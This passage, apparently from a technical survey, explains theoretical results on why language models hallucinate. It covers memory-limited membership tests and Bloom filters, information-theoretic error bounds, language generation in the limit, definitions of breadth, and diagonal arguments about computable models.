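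An input can have a high likelihood and still be unlike the training data. For example, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. But fewer than three runs in 100,000 come out all heads, so someone who saw 100 heads in a row would have good reason to suspect a different coin. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) used this principle to test whether an input's likelihood is typical of the training distribution, not just whether it is high. The test succeeded in several of the hard cases from the earlier paper. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) suggested other safeguards, such as reducing the number of dimensions in the data or comparing the model's results with those of a simple normal distribution.

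These experiments were on images, but text can also be predictable without being familiar, so the probability of a question's wording is weak evidence about whether a language model can answer it. A question about the birthday of a John Smith in Leeds consists of common words, so the model may give it a fairly high probability. A question about the birthday of the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan contains a much rarer name, but the training data are far more likely to include the answer. A typicality test wouldn't solve this problem, because a question about an obscure person can be typical.

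### Finite data, architecture or objective

A finite sample limits how many questions a learner can answer, but the learner can still abstain on the rest. If it must also answer questions it hasn't memorised, it needs an assumption about how far its examples generalise. More data of the same kind doesn't remove this need. In the impossibility theorems for out-of-distribution detection, detection fails even if the sample grows without limit, because the sample contains only familiar inputs.

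Architecture affects how a learner behaves on inputs far from its training data. An RBF network keeps its training examples and its confidence falls far from them, whereas a ReLU network keeps only its weights and its confidence can rise. Language models also keep only their weights. Those weights could indirectly encode which questions the data answered, but nothing in the architecture guarantees that they do.

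The most direct obstacle for language models is their pretraining objective, which rewards guessing. The noise-image experiments show that changing the objective alone can lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs, including types of image not used in training. Developers can similarly train a language model to abstain on questions it gets wrong. Without further assumptions, though, training on a finite set of such questions cannot guarantee that the model will abstain correctly on every new kind of question.

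## Does limited memory make a model mistake falsehoods for facts?

A program that stores every training question with its answer and abstains on everything else never makes a mistake, but its memory has to grow with its data. A language model has a fixed number of parameters. Suppose such a model has seen every fact that users will ask about in error-free training data, and only has to reject claims it hasn't seen. The missing mass is then zero, so a lack of data cannot force any errors. Guo and Li proved in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) that even then, a model with too little memory will accept some falsehoods. Under a common training objective, the optimal model with that little memory accepts them as confidently as it accepts the facts.

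### Bloom filters

Guo and Li describe the model's task as a membership test, in which a program decides whether an item belongs to a set it stored earlier. Programmers often do this with very little memory. A web browser, for instance, can check addresses against a list of dangerous sites without holding the list itself. One tool for this is the Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom described in 1970.

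A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To store an item, the program computes several positions in the row from the item, using fixed formulas called hash functions, and sets the bits there to 1. The positions look random, but the same item always gives the same ones. To test an item, the program computes its positions again. If any of those bits is 0, the program never stored the item, so it rejects it. If all of them are 1, the program accepts the item.

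The filter accepts every stored item. It also accepts some items that were never stored, because stored items happen to have set all the bits it checks for them to 1. With seven hash functions and 9.6 bits per stored item, it accepts about 1% of items that were never stored, regardless of item length. It gives the same output for these as for stored items, so a user cannot tell which acceptances are wrong.

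### The memory each fact needs

A counting argument gives the least memory that any method could use. Suppose a memory must accept all n facts but only a fraction ε of other plausible claims, and that facts are very rare among plausible claims. The memory's contents determine which claims it accepts. For any given contents, the chance that n randomly selected facts are all accepted is about εⁿ. Covering every possible selection therefore takes at least (1/ε)ⁿ different contents, or log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. For ε = 1%, this is 6.6 bits, about two thirds of what a Bloom filter uses.

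Guo and Li extend this to models that give each claim a confidence score between 0 and 1. Let μ_K be the distribution of scores for facts and μ_N the distribution for non-facts. When facts are rare, the least memory per fact is the smallest value, among score distributions that meet the chosen error limits, of

KL(μ_K || μ_N) = Σ μ_K(x) · log₂(μ_K(x) / μ_N(x)), summed over the scores x

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if facts and non-facts get the same scores, and it grows as their scores separate. If every fact and a fraction ε of non-facts score 1, it equals log₂(1/ε). "Memory" here means the information the parameters contain about which claims are facts, which can be far less than the size of the model.

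For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates per person, the formula gives:

| Bits per fact | Share of false claims accepted | Wrong dates accepted per person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.3 | 10% | 36 |
| 6.6 | 1% | 3.6 |
| 10.0 | 0.1% | 0.36 |
| 15.2 | 0.003% | 0.01 |

A model can do better than this for people whose birthdays were in the data, because storing the date outright takes log₂ 365, or 8.5 bits, and rules out all 364 wrong dates. The formula applies when the model must also reject dates for a much larger number of strangers, meaning people it has no data on. With 6.6 bits per fact, a filter would accept at least one date for 97% of strangers. A model can reach the last row of the table by using 8.5 bits for the date and another 6.6 to recognise the name, enough to reject 99% of strangers' names. With only 8.5 bits per person, it could give the right date for everyone in its data but would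 have no memory left for telling them from strangers.

Guo and Li point out that the memory needed to reject every falsehood grows without limit as the number of plausible claims grows. The growth is slow, however. In a world of 8 billion people, a perfect record of 10 million people's birthdays, including who each person is, takes about 20 bits per birthday, or 25 megabytes in all.

### Why the errors are confident

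Guo and Li prove that, when facts are rare, a model with limited memory minimises its log-loss only by giving every fact the same high score, giving a fraction q of non-facts exactly that score too, and giving all other non-facts a score of zero. With b bits per fact, q = 2⁻ᵇ. Log-loss penalises a score of x by −ln x if the claim is a fact and by −ln(1 − x) if it is not. Forgetting some facts or giving doubtful claims a middling score would lead to a higher loss with the same memory.

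The memory works like a filter. The model can safely give a score of zero to any claim the filter rules out. Nothing in its memory separates the remaining falsehoods from the facts, so the model gives them all the same score. That score is high because most of the training claims that pass the filter are facts. If training uses equal numbers of facts and non-facts and the filter lets through 1% of the non-facts, one falsehood passes for every hundred facts, and the best score is about 99%.

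That 99% is perfectly calibrated for the training mix. But if someone tests all 365 dates for one person, the filter accepts the true date and about 3.6 wrong ones, all at 99% confidence. Only 22% of the accepted dates are then right. A higher threshold doesn't help, because any threshold that rejects one of these falsehoods also rejects every fact.

### Experiments with transformers

Guo and Li first trained three small transformers on random strings of 15 letters. They chose 15,145 strings as facts and trained each model to score these high and all other strings low. Every training step used all the facts and an equal number of new random strings. The models had 8,767, 15,145 and 33,085 parameters, or 0.6 to 2.2 parameters per fact.

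Some non-facts scored as high as the facts, as the theorem predicts. In the model with one parameter per fact, the divergence between the two sets of scores was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the losses the model reached. When Guo and Li put more weight on recognising facts, the model recognised them more reliably but accepted far more non-facts. They recommend emphasising rejecting non-facts in training, because models trained this way also stored more information about each fact.

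They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, to recognise 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs had realistic prefixes and valid check digits. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters, here 104,448 or 208,896. Across twelve runs, the divergence was 14 to 22% above the minimum. The model learned faster because of its earlier training, but the final trade-off wasn't noticeably better.

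These models had very little memory for the task. In one ISBN run, the scores reflected about 3.4 bits per fact, and even an ideal filter with that much memory would accept 9% of non-facts as facts. The experiments therefore support the predicted form of the errors, but they don't show how often a large chatbot makes them. The models were also trained on claims labeled true or false, and a chatbot's pretraining has no such labels.

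An experiment by Pan and colleagues, which Guo and Li cite, is closer to pretraining and used 400,000 invented personal profiles. For people who appeared only four times in the training text, a model with 7.2 million parameters got almost everything wrong, and one with about 253 million reached about 40% accuracy. Both wrote fluent but false profiles when they lacked the facts.

### Errors on facts the model has seen

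Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, combine poor storage with missing data. They consider N questions, each with K equally likely answers and no pattern linking them. A learner sees the answers to M of the questions, compresses them into B bits, and must then answer every question. Its error rate E satisfies

E ≥ (M/N) · δ*(B/M) + (1 − M/N) · (1 − 1/K)

The second term is the cost of guessing on questions the learner never saw. In the first, δ*(r) is the lowest possible error rate on seen questions when the learner has r bits for each. It is the error rate D at which

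log₂ K − h(D) − D · log₂(K − 1) = r

where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D). Perfect recall takes log₂ K bits per answer, and with no memory the learner can only guess.

Perfectly recalling an answer with ten possible values takes 3.32 bits, so 160 bits can hold 48 answers. If the learner spreads those 160 bits over 500 answers, it gets at least 65% of them wrong, and over 2,000 answers, at least 79%. Although the learner becomes less reliable on the answers it has seen, seeing more of them lowers its overall error rate. With 5,000 questions in all, that rate falls from 89% with 50 seen answers to 86% with 2,000.

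If a learner that has seen all 5,000 answers spreads its 160 bits of memory evenly across them, it can get about 845 right, but it cannot tell which ones, so it does not know when to abstain. If it instead stores 48 answers perfectly and guesses the rest, it gets only about 543 right, but it could abstain on everything except the 48 and make no errors. On a test that counts only correct answers, the learner scores higher by spreading its memory evenly.

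The bound assumes that the learner is given a list of the questions it has seen, and that this list doesn't count toward its memory. The list can take more memory than the answers. For example, recording which 48 of 5,000 questions a learner has seen takes about 387 bits, while storing their answers takes 160. Wang and colleagues also give a version of the bound that counts the list. Guo and Li's bound already includes this memory, because their model has to reject everything it hasn't seen.

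To test the idea, Wang and colleagues taught language models random facts that each linked an invented name to a digit from 0 to 9. They again used LoRA, whose rank setting controls the number of added parameters. Guessing gives an error rate of 90%. For Qwen3-8B, the error rates on facts it had been taught were:

| Facts taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
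| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

Rewording the question made recall worse. A 32-billion-parameter model that had learned 8,192 facts got 33% wrong when asked directly and 57% wrong when asked with different wording.

The pattern matches the theory, but a shortage of space probably doesn't explain it. Even at rank 4, LoRA adds about 3 million parameters to Qwen3-8B, and 8,192 digits amount to only 27,000 bits. That is about a hundredth of a bit per parameter, whereas Guo and Li's fine-tuned models stored around 0.2 bits per parameter. Each fact appeared only about 20 times in training, and models with more added parameters may have learned faster. The results show that a model can get a fact wrong after seeing it repeatedly. But the models had to answer every question, so their errors don't show that a model would accept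 a false claim.

### Competition between rules and facts

A language model also has to store grammar, arithmetic and other rules. Guo and Li argue that these take priority, because learning a rule that applies to millions of sentences lowers the training loss more than learning one person's birthday. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides the information that a model retains from its training data into three parts: the rules, arbitrary facts, and a record of which examples happened to be in the training set. This record takes up memory but adds no information about the world beyond the rules and facts.

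Suppose a model retains at most C bits in total, of which at least C_rule go to rules and C_ex to the record of examples. If it accepts all n arbitrary facts, and facts are rare among plausible claims, then

share of false claims accepted ≥ 2^(−(C − C_rule − C_ex)/n)

For example, a model with 10 million bits of memory and a million facts to store could use 10 bits per fact and accept only 0.1% of false claims. If rules take up 3.4 million of those bits, 6.6 bits remain per fact, and the model must accept at least 1% of false claims. Each bit per fact used for something else doubles this minimum rate.

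Xu and colleagues tested this on an artificial network of family-like relations. For example, if Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, a rule implies that Carol is Alice's grandmother. They trained transformers with 0.66 to 18.4 million parameters on 24,704 arbitrary facts and some of the facts that followed from them. They varied the number of rules from 16 to 6,400 but kept the number of training facts the same. For models of the same size, more rules generally led to more false claims scoring above the threshold. With large enough models, no false claims scored above it.

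Competition for memory is one explanation, but the choice of threshold may be another. Xu and colleagues set the threshold low enough to accept every true statement, including implied facts that were not in the training data. Failing to infer just one of these implied facts could therefore lower the threshold and cause many false claims to be accepted, even if the model had stored all the arbitrary facts well.

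### Whether large models are short of memory

A common estimate, from experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, is that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter for random data. At 2 bits, a model with 7 billion parameters could store about 900 million birthdays at 15 bits each. Birthdays alone would not fill a large model, but there are many other kinds of arbitrary facts.

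Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. Across 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. Newer models did no detectably better than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved quickly at reasoning. This would be expected if better training methods can compress skills but not arbitrary facts. Even the largest model could not reliably name both the field and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

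A wrong answer in Li's test doesn't prove that the model ran out of memory. Calderon and colleagues found that the best models stored rare facts from Wikipedia only a few percentage points less often than popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. More memory would not necessarily close the recall gap. However, their storage test checked whether a model could complete a true passage, not whether it could reject a false one. In the birthday example, completing a true passage takes 8.5 bits and rejecting a false one takes about 15, so a model could pass the storage test and still lack the memory to recognise a stranger's name as new.

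The usual estimates of capacity may also be too low. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained small transformers on up to 49,920 random facts until the models recalled every fact. The width a one-layer network needed grew only logarithmically with the number of facts. They attribute earlier studies' more pessimistic results to short training and poorly tuned settings. However, their training could repeat each fact up to 40,000 times, while an arbitrary fact may appear only once in a chatbot's training data. The networks also had a separate trainable vector for every entity, so their total size still grew roughly in line with the number of entities. Like Calderon and colleagues, Basareh and colleagues tested whether models recalled facts, not whether they rejected false claims.

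Facts take less memory when some can be derived from others. When Wang and colleagues derived 8,192 answers from 820 underlying facts, the error rate was 9%, compared with 45% when all the answers were independent. Basareh and colleagues likewise found that transformers could store more facts when some followed from others. This doesn't help with arbitrary facts such as birthdays.

An external database avoids the memory limit because it can store exact records so that the model's parameters don't have to. Guo and Li give this as a reason search should reduce hallucination, but did not test it.

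### Forgetting facts to reject more falsehoods

A model can also reject more falsehoods by giving up some facts. Xu and colleagues prove that if facts are rare and a model with b bits per fact accepts a share α of the facts, then

share of false claims accepted ≥ 2^(−(b + h(α))/α)

A model with 6.6 bits of memory per fact that accepts every fact must also accept at least 1% of false claims. If it rejects a tenth of the facts, the minimum falls to 0.4%. If it rejects half, the minimum is one in 40,000, because the model can use about twice as much memory for each fact it keeps. Guo and Li describe a method that reaches these minimums for large sets of facts, but it is too slow for practical use.

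For a medical reference tool, forgetting half the facts may be worthwhile if it makes errors this rare. But developers can't achieve this just by withholding some of the answers of a model that follows the log-loss strategy. The falsehoods it accepts have the same score as its facts, so withholding half of its answers at random would lower the share of false claims it accepts only from 1% to 0.5%. To get closer to one in 40,000, the model has to store fewer facts in more detail from the start, which requires a training objective that penalises accepting a falsehood more heavily than forgetting a fact.

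## Can a model produce everything true and nothing false?

A model with limited memory can reject more falsehoods if it gives up some facts. For many learning problems, this tradeoff remains even with unlimited memory and computing power and an endless supply of true examples. The proofs don't assume that the model is calibrated. They are relevant to the claim that any useful learner must err, if "useful" means able to produce the full range of valid statements.

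### Generating without identifying

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game between a learner and an adversary. A "language" here is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all true statements about some subject. Both players know a list of candidate languages, which may be infinite. The adversary secretly picks one of them, K, and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string in K eventually appears. After each new string, the learner outputs a string of its own. It gets no examples of invalid strings and no feedback on its outputs. The learner generates in the limit if, from some point on, every string it outputs belongs to K and has not yet been revealed.

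In 1967, Mark Gold studied a harder task in the same setting, in which the learner must identify K by naming the right candidate every time from some point on. Gold proved that this is impossible in general, even for simple families of languages. Few families allow it, and Dana Angluin later worked out exactly which ones.

A small example shows how the two tasks differ. Suppose all the statements have the form "the spring flowed in year n", and time has no beginning or end. The spring has either always flowed or flowed every year since some first year. These possible histories are nested, because every statement that is true of a spring that began in 1650 is also true of one that began in 1649 or has always flowed. If the earliest record so far is from 1650, the learner can say that the spring flowed in any later year without ever making a mistake, because this is true in every history that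 fits the records.

Identifying the language is impossible, however. The adversary reveals 1650, 1651, 1652 and so on until the learner guesses that the spring began in 1650. The learner has to guess this at some point, because the records could continue in the same way forever, and then it would be the right answer. The adversary next reveals 1649 and carries on with later years until the learner guesses 1649, then reveals 1648, and so on. Every year appears eventually, so the spring has always flowed, yet the learner has guessed wrong infinitely often. (Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, because it builds the hard case from the learner's own responses.)

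Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation in the limit is possible for every countable family, meaning one whose candidates can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The learner can't always rely on strings that all the remaining candidates share, because there may be no new ones. Instead, it works down the list:

1. After t strings, it takes the first t candidates and discards any that lack a revealed string.
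2. It calls a remaining candidate critical if every remaining candidate before it on the list contains it.
3. It outputs a new string from the last critical candidate.

If an earlier candidate lacks a string in K, the learner discards the candidate when that string appears. Once all such candidates are gone, K is critical from then on. Each critical candidate is a subset of the ones before it, so the last one is K or a subset of K, and everything the learner outputs is valid. The learner has no way to detect that it has reached this point. It may also generate from ever thinner subsets of K, which led Kleinberg and Mullainathan to ask whether a learner must give up breadth to achieve validity.

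### The cost of covering everything

The cautious learner in the example never mentions a year before the earliest record. If the spring has always flowed, the learner leaves out infinitely many true statements, no matter when it stops reading records. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, proved that no learner can solve this problem, using a family of integers that works just like the spring.

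Suppose a learner could eventually cover everything true while producing at most finitely many falsehoods. The adversary reveals years from 1650 on until the learner can produce statements about only finitely many years before 1650. This must happen, because the spring may have begun in 1650, which would make the statements about earlier years false. The adversary then reveals 1649 and repeats the procedure. Every year eventually appears, so all the statements are true, but at infinitely many points the learner was leaving out infinitely many of them, which contradicts the assumption. Charikar and Pabbaraju also ruled out randomised learners that succeed with probability above one half.

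Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved a similar result for learners that receive random samples from a fixed source rather than examples chosen by an adversary. If a family isn't identifiable, no model that writes one token at a time can be relied on to reach full breadth without producing invalid strings, however large the sample. Their proof covers any generator for which a program can decide whether a given string is a possible output. If such a generator had full breadth and produced no invalid strings, a learner could use it to work out which strings belong to K, and so identify K. If breadth is not required, the probability that a suitable learner can still produce an invalid string falls exponentially with the sample size, for any countable family.

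Charikar and Pabbaraju's first proof covered every generator but only a particular family. The proof for random samples covered every non-identifiable family but not every generator. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) removed both restrictions in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*.

### Definitions of breadth

The answer also depends on what counts as breadth. Let G be the set of strings that a trained generator can output. Theorists have used four main definitions:

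- **Exact breadth:** G contains every valid string that was not in the training data, and nothing else.
- **Approximate breadth:** G contains only valid strings and leaves out at most finitely many.
- **Unambiguous generation:** G may contain invalid strings and leave out valid ones, but it differs from K in fewer strings than it does from any other candidate.
- **Exhaustive generation:** G contains at most finitely many invalid strings, and together with the training data and the learner's earlier outputs it covers all of K.

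Exact breadth and unambiguous generation are possible for the same families that allow identification. Angluin's condition for these families is that every candidate L has a "tell-tale", a finite set of strings from L such that no smaller candidate inside L contains them all. The candidate "the spring has always flowed" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of years also fits a spring that began flowing before the earliest of them.

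Approximate breadth and exhaustive generation require a weaker condition, which lets a smaller candidate contain the tell-tale as long as it lacks only finitely many of L's strings. Suppose the spring flowed either every year or every year but one. No finite set of records can rule out a dry year, so the learner can't identify the language or reach exact breadth. But after t records, it can generate all the years more than t years away from 1650. This always leaves out only finitely many years, and eventually they include the dry year, if there was one.

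The learner's set of years keeps changing, though. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that if a learner must eventually settle on a fixed set, approximate breadth is possible only under Angluin's full condition. Without that requirement, they found that the following families allow each combination of breadth and error:

| True statements | No false statements | Finitely many false statements | Infinitely many false statements |
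| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None left out | Angluin's condition | Weaker condition | Every countable family |
| Finitely many left out | Weaker condition | Weaker condition | Every countable family |
| Infinitely many produced | Every countable family | Every countable family | Every countable family |

The last column is easy to achieve, because a generator that can output every string can output every true one. Ordinary language models belong in this column, no matter how rarely they output a falsehood, because they give every string a positive probability.

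### Partial breadth and occasional errors

More recent work measures breadth more finely, using density. Density is the share of the first n valid strings, in a fixed order, that the learner ever outputs, as n grows. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes Kleinberg and Wei's result that for every countable family, some learner reaches a density of one half while making only finitely many errors. No learner can guarantee more, because strings the adversary has already revealed don't count, and the adversary can reveal strings as fast as the learner outputs them.

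This is compatible with the impossibility of exact breadth. As older records of the spring arrive, more years become safe to mention, and given endless time the learner can fill in half of them. Exact breadth requires the learner to be able to stop reading at some point and produce all the rest by itself, which is closer to the situation of a chatbot with a training cutoff. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) also requires the learner to produce the more important strings in good time. It proves strong impossibility results for learners that must eventually stop making errors, but shows that learners allowed to hallucinate occasionally can achieve timely breadth.

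Panigrahi and colleagues also consider learners that keep making errors forever, but only at a limited rate. A learner can generate from any countable family with only finitely many errors. But for every error rate above zero, they constructed an uncountable family that a learner can generate from at that rate but no lower. In one construction, the strings are divided into blocks, roughly the same share of each block is invalid, and any combination of strings can make up that share. The adversary can then make invalid whichever strings the learner tries first.

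Birthdays in an endless population are another family of this kind, because there are uncountably many ways to assign dates to people. The adversary could choose each person's birthday after seeing the learner's guess, so the learner might never get one right. The theorem that generation is always possible for countable families therefore does not apply to arbitrary facts like these.

Tolerating more errors doesn't always increase breadth either. For one family, Panigrahi and colleagues proved that no learner can guarantee a density above zero, whatever its error rate.

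### What truthful data cannot teach

In *No Free Lunch*, Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024) asked what a learner can achieve with a truthful sample of a given size. They first considered a learner that has to choose from a fixed set of models. Even with only two models, one of them harmless, no sample is large enough to ensure that the learner chooses the harmless one in the worst case.

In their construction, statements are numbers between 0 and 1. Model A outputs random numbers from the lower half, and model B from the upper half. In one possible world, every number in the lower half is valid, but only finitely many in the upper half are. In the other world, the reverse is true. In both worlds, half of the data come from each half of the range, so the samples look the same unless a number repeats. But in the first world model A never hallucinates and model B practically always does, while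 in the second their roles are swapped. In at least one of these worlds, the learner has more than a one-in-three chance of picking the model that hallucinates.

Repeats are unlikely only if the number of scattered points is much larger than the square of the sample size. In any particular world, a large enough sample would therefore contain repeats, which would reveal the answer. The theorem shows that no single sample size works in every world, but a model might still succeed in each world once its sample is large enough.

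A learner that may output any distribution can avoid hallucination by reciting its training data. Wu and colleagues therefore also require the model to be as informative as the source. For example, it might have to put at least as much probability as the source does on statements outside the sample. They prove that this is possible if the learner knows in advance that the set of facts belongs to a class with a finite VC dimension d, the measure of richness introduced earlier. To keep the hallucination rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner needs on the order of

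(d · ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. It keeps every set of facts in the class that fits the data. It then considers only models that would hallucinate at a rate below ε whichever of these sets is the true one, and picks the most informative. The true set is among those it kept, so the chosen model is safe. The source itself very probably passes the same test, so the chosen model is at least as informative as the source. This resembles the agreement strategy, but with a small allowance for error.

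Wu and colleagues don't have an efficient way to carry out this procedure, and the learner's prior knowledge has to be correct. For birthdays, d is again too large for the guarantee to help much.

Restricting the set of facts doesn't help if the available models are unsuitable. Suppose two lists of 100 statements have one statement in common, the true statements are exactly those on one of the lists, and the training data contain only the shared statement. An unrestricted learner can avoid falsehoods by repeating that statement. A learner that must choose between two models, each of which draws evenly from one list, can do no better than choose at random. If it chooses the wrong model, 99% of the output is false.

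### Detecting hallucinations from examples

A developer who can't prevent hallucinations might still hope to detect them. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, imagine a detector that receives a stream of true statements and can check whether a model can produce any given statement. From some point on, the detector must be right about whether the model can produce a falsehood.

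They proved that detecting hallucination is possible for exactly the families that are identifiable. Suppose a model can say that the spring flowed in any year. The model hallucinates if and only if the spring had a beginning. The adversary reveals years from 1650 on until the detector says that the model hallucinates, then adds 1649 and waits for the detector to say so again, and so on back through the years. Every year is eventually revealed, so the model never hallucinates, but the detector says infinitely often that it does.

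Karbasi and colleagues' general proof shows how a learner could use a working detector to identify K. The learner runs the detector on each candidate language as if it were a model. The detector flags candidates that contain strings outside K, and the revealed strings rule out candidates that lack part of K. The first candidate on the list to pass both tests is K.

Labelled false examples make detection possible for every countable family. In this version, the adversary goes through all statements, true and false, and labels each one correctly. The detector reports a hallucination once it finds that the model can produce a statement labelled false. In the example, labelling the statement that the spring flowed in 1649 as false reveals the hallucination, which no number of true records could do. Kalavasis and colleagues build on one of Gold's results on identification to show that labelled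 examples also make exact breadth possible for every countable family.

Even so, the detector can never confirm that a model is free of hallucinations. If the model's only falsehood is the billionth statement to be labeled, the detector will classify the model as hallucination-free until then. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples a reliable detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong.

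### Consequences for human feedback

Karbasi et al. and Kalavasis et al. both see their results as support for post-training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and developers train the model to produce more outputs like the highly rated ones. Raters can mark particular statements as false, which gives the model information about what not to say. But they label only a small fraction of what a model could say, and they may approve plausible falsehoods they can't check.

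A label's usefulness also depends on how much it rules out. Learning that the spring was dry in 1649 rules out every earlier starting year, but learning that Ann was not born on 3 May rules out only one date in 365. So for arbitrary facts, feedback mostly can't supply the right answer, though it might teach the model to withhold a wrong one.

Such information can come from pretraining text as well as human feedback. "The spring was dry in 1649" is itself a true sentence, so it could appear in that text, whereas the theory treats each statement as a string with no meaning. True statements can also rule out false ones. If each person on a fixed list has one birthday, Ann's true birthday rules out the other 364 dates, and no possible set of true birthdays contains another. Angluin's condition then holds, and true examples are enough once every birthday has appeared.

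### From infinite languages to finite models

All four definitions of breadth count strings regardless of how likely they are. The conflict between breadth and validity is much milder if strings are weighted by their probability. With random samples from a fixed source, the missing mass shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. A program that only outputs its training texts at random will eventually cover nearly everything the source is likely to produce, without any falsehoods. It still leaves out infinitely many strings, but together they have very little probability. Kalavasis and colleagues pose as an open problem how much of the source's probability a generator must miss if it may hallucinate at a given rate.

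The theorems show that for many families, a system that never hallucinates must leave out some valid statements. A chatbot can do this by saying "I don't know", so the theorems don't show that a deployed system has to hallucinate. The missing mass can be large for samples of realistic size, but the theorems don't show how many of its users' questions a chatbot would have to decline.

Strictly speaking, the impossibility results don't apply to texts of limited length. There are only finitely many such texts, so there are only finitely many possible sets of true ones. Any finite collection of such sets satisfies Angluin's condition, so with enough data a learner could produce everything true and nothing false.

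However, the amount of data required may be unrealistic. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with two candidates, the set of all strings and the set of strings with an even number of characters. A learner can guess "even" until it sees an odd string, but no fixed number of examples guarantees that its guess is right, because the adversary can hold back the odd strings for an arbitrarily long time. Similarly, if the spring can't have begun before 10,000 BC, the learner can assume that it began in the year of the earliest record it has seen. This guess becomes correct only when the record of the spring's first year appears, no matter how many records of later years the learner has already seen.

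## Do proofs from computability theory make hallucination unavoidable?

In language generation in the limit, the adversary can choose the truth in response to the learner's guesses. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) apply a similar idea to every language model that a computer can run. They treat a model as a program that gives an output for every input, and assume each question has exactly one correct output. Training can supply any finite number of correct question-and-answer pairs. They define a model as hallucinating if it gets at least one question wrong at every stage of its training.

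### The diagonal argument

Suppose that all answers are whole numbers and that a program can list the models one after another. The start of the list might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | **4** | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 4 | **2** | 9 | 5 |
| Model 3 | 3 | 2 | **6** | 5 |
| Model 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 | **1** |
| Truth, version A | 5 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
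| Truth, version B | 5 | 4 | 10 | 6 |

Version A adds 1 to each number on the diagonal. Model 1 is then wrong on question 1, model 2 on question 2, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. Model 1 gets the other three questions right.

Version B sets the true answer to question k at one more than the largest answer that models 1 to k give. Model 1 now gets every question wrong, and model 1,000 gets question 1,000 and every later question wrong. If the list of questions never ends, each model makes infinitely many errors.

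More training doesn't help, because Xu and colleagues give each model a separate row for every stage of its training. They order the rows so that the model in row k has trained only on questions that come before question k. Its training therefore never includes the correct answer to question k, which they define to differ from the model's answer.

A program can compute these truths by running the listed models. This works for all models whose running time is at most some fixed power of the input's length, which according to Xu and colleagues includes all existing ones. The method can't cover all computable models at once, because the list would then include the program that computes the truth, which never errs. For computable models in general, Xu and colleagues therefore construct a separate truth for each model. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) proved in *Hallucinations are inevitable but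 can be made statistically negligible* that a single truth can make all computable models err, but no program can compute that truth.

### What the argument establishes

The argument depends on choosing the truth after the models are fixed. If a computable truth is fixed first, the program that computes it gets every answer right. The theorem for individual models therefore means that no model can be right in every possible world, but a model could still be right in the actual one.

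Xu and colleagues argue that their result applies to the real world because their formal world is part of it. But the answers in the table are true only because someone defined them to contradict the models, unlike the answer to a user's question about a birthday or a drug dose. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) extends the argument to models that choose outputs at random and to questions with several acceptable answers. It also offers a more natural example, in which a model is asked for a grammatical sentence that it cannot generate. Any sentence the model produces is wrong. A refusal would not mislead anyone, although the paper counts it as a failure to complete the task.

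Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. But if a model answers a question outside its training data, even after declining any number of others, its answer is wrong in some possible world. For example, they prove that for every computable model there is an ordering of items, such as a ranking of films, on which the model keeps misjudging new pairs. The earlier rankings don't determine how two new films compare, so the truth can always be the opposite of the model's answer.

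The theorem thus supports the claim that every model that has to answer will get some input wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes from the same argument that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". This much stronger claim doesn't follow, because the argument doesn't establish how often people ask the questions that a model gets wrong.

### Counting errors and weighting them

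Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on without end. One model gets the first 20 questions right and all later ones wrong. It errs on infinitely many questions, but users ask one of them only (1/2)²⁰ of the time, or about once in a million. Another model gets only question 1 wrong, but half of its replies are false because users ask that question half the time.

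Suzuki and colleagues use this difference to answer the diagonal argument. They prove that there is a training method whose error rate falls below any chosen level, with probability as close to 1 as desired, once the training set is large enough. They assume that the training questions are drawn independently from the same source as users' questions, and that every training answer is acceptable. The result holds whatever the acceptable answers are, even if every computable model gets infinitely many inputs wrong.

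Their method memorises the training set and returns an empty reply to any other question. Even if every empty reply counts as an error, the error rate is at most the missing mass, which shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

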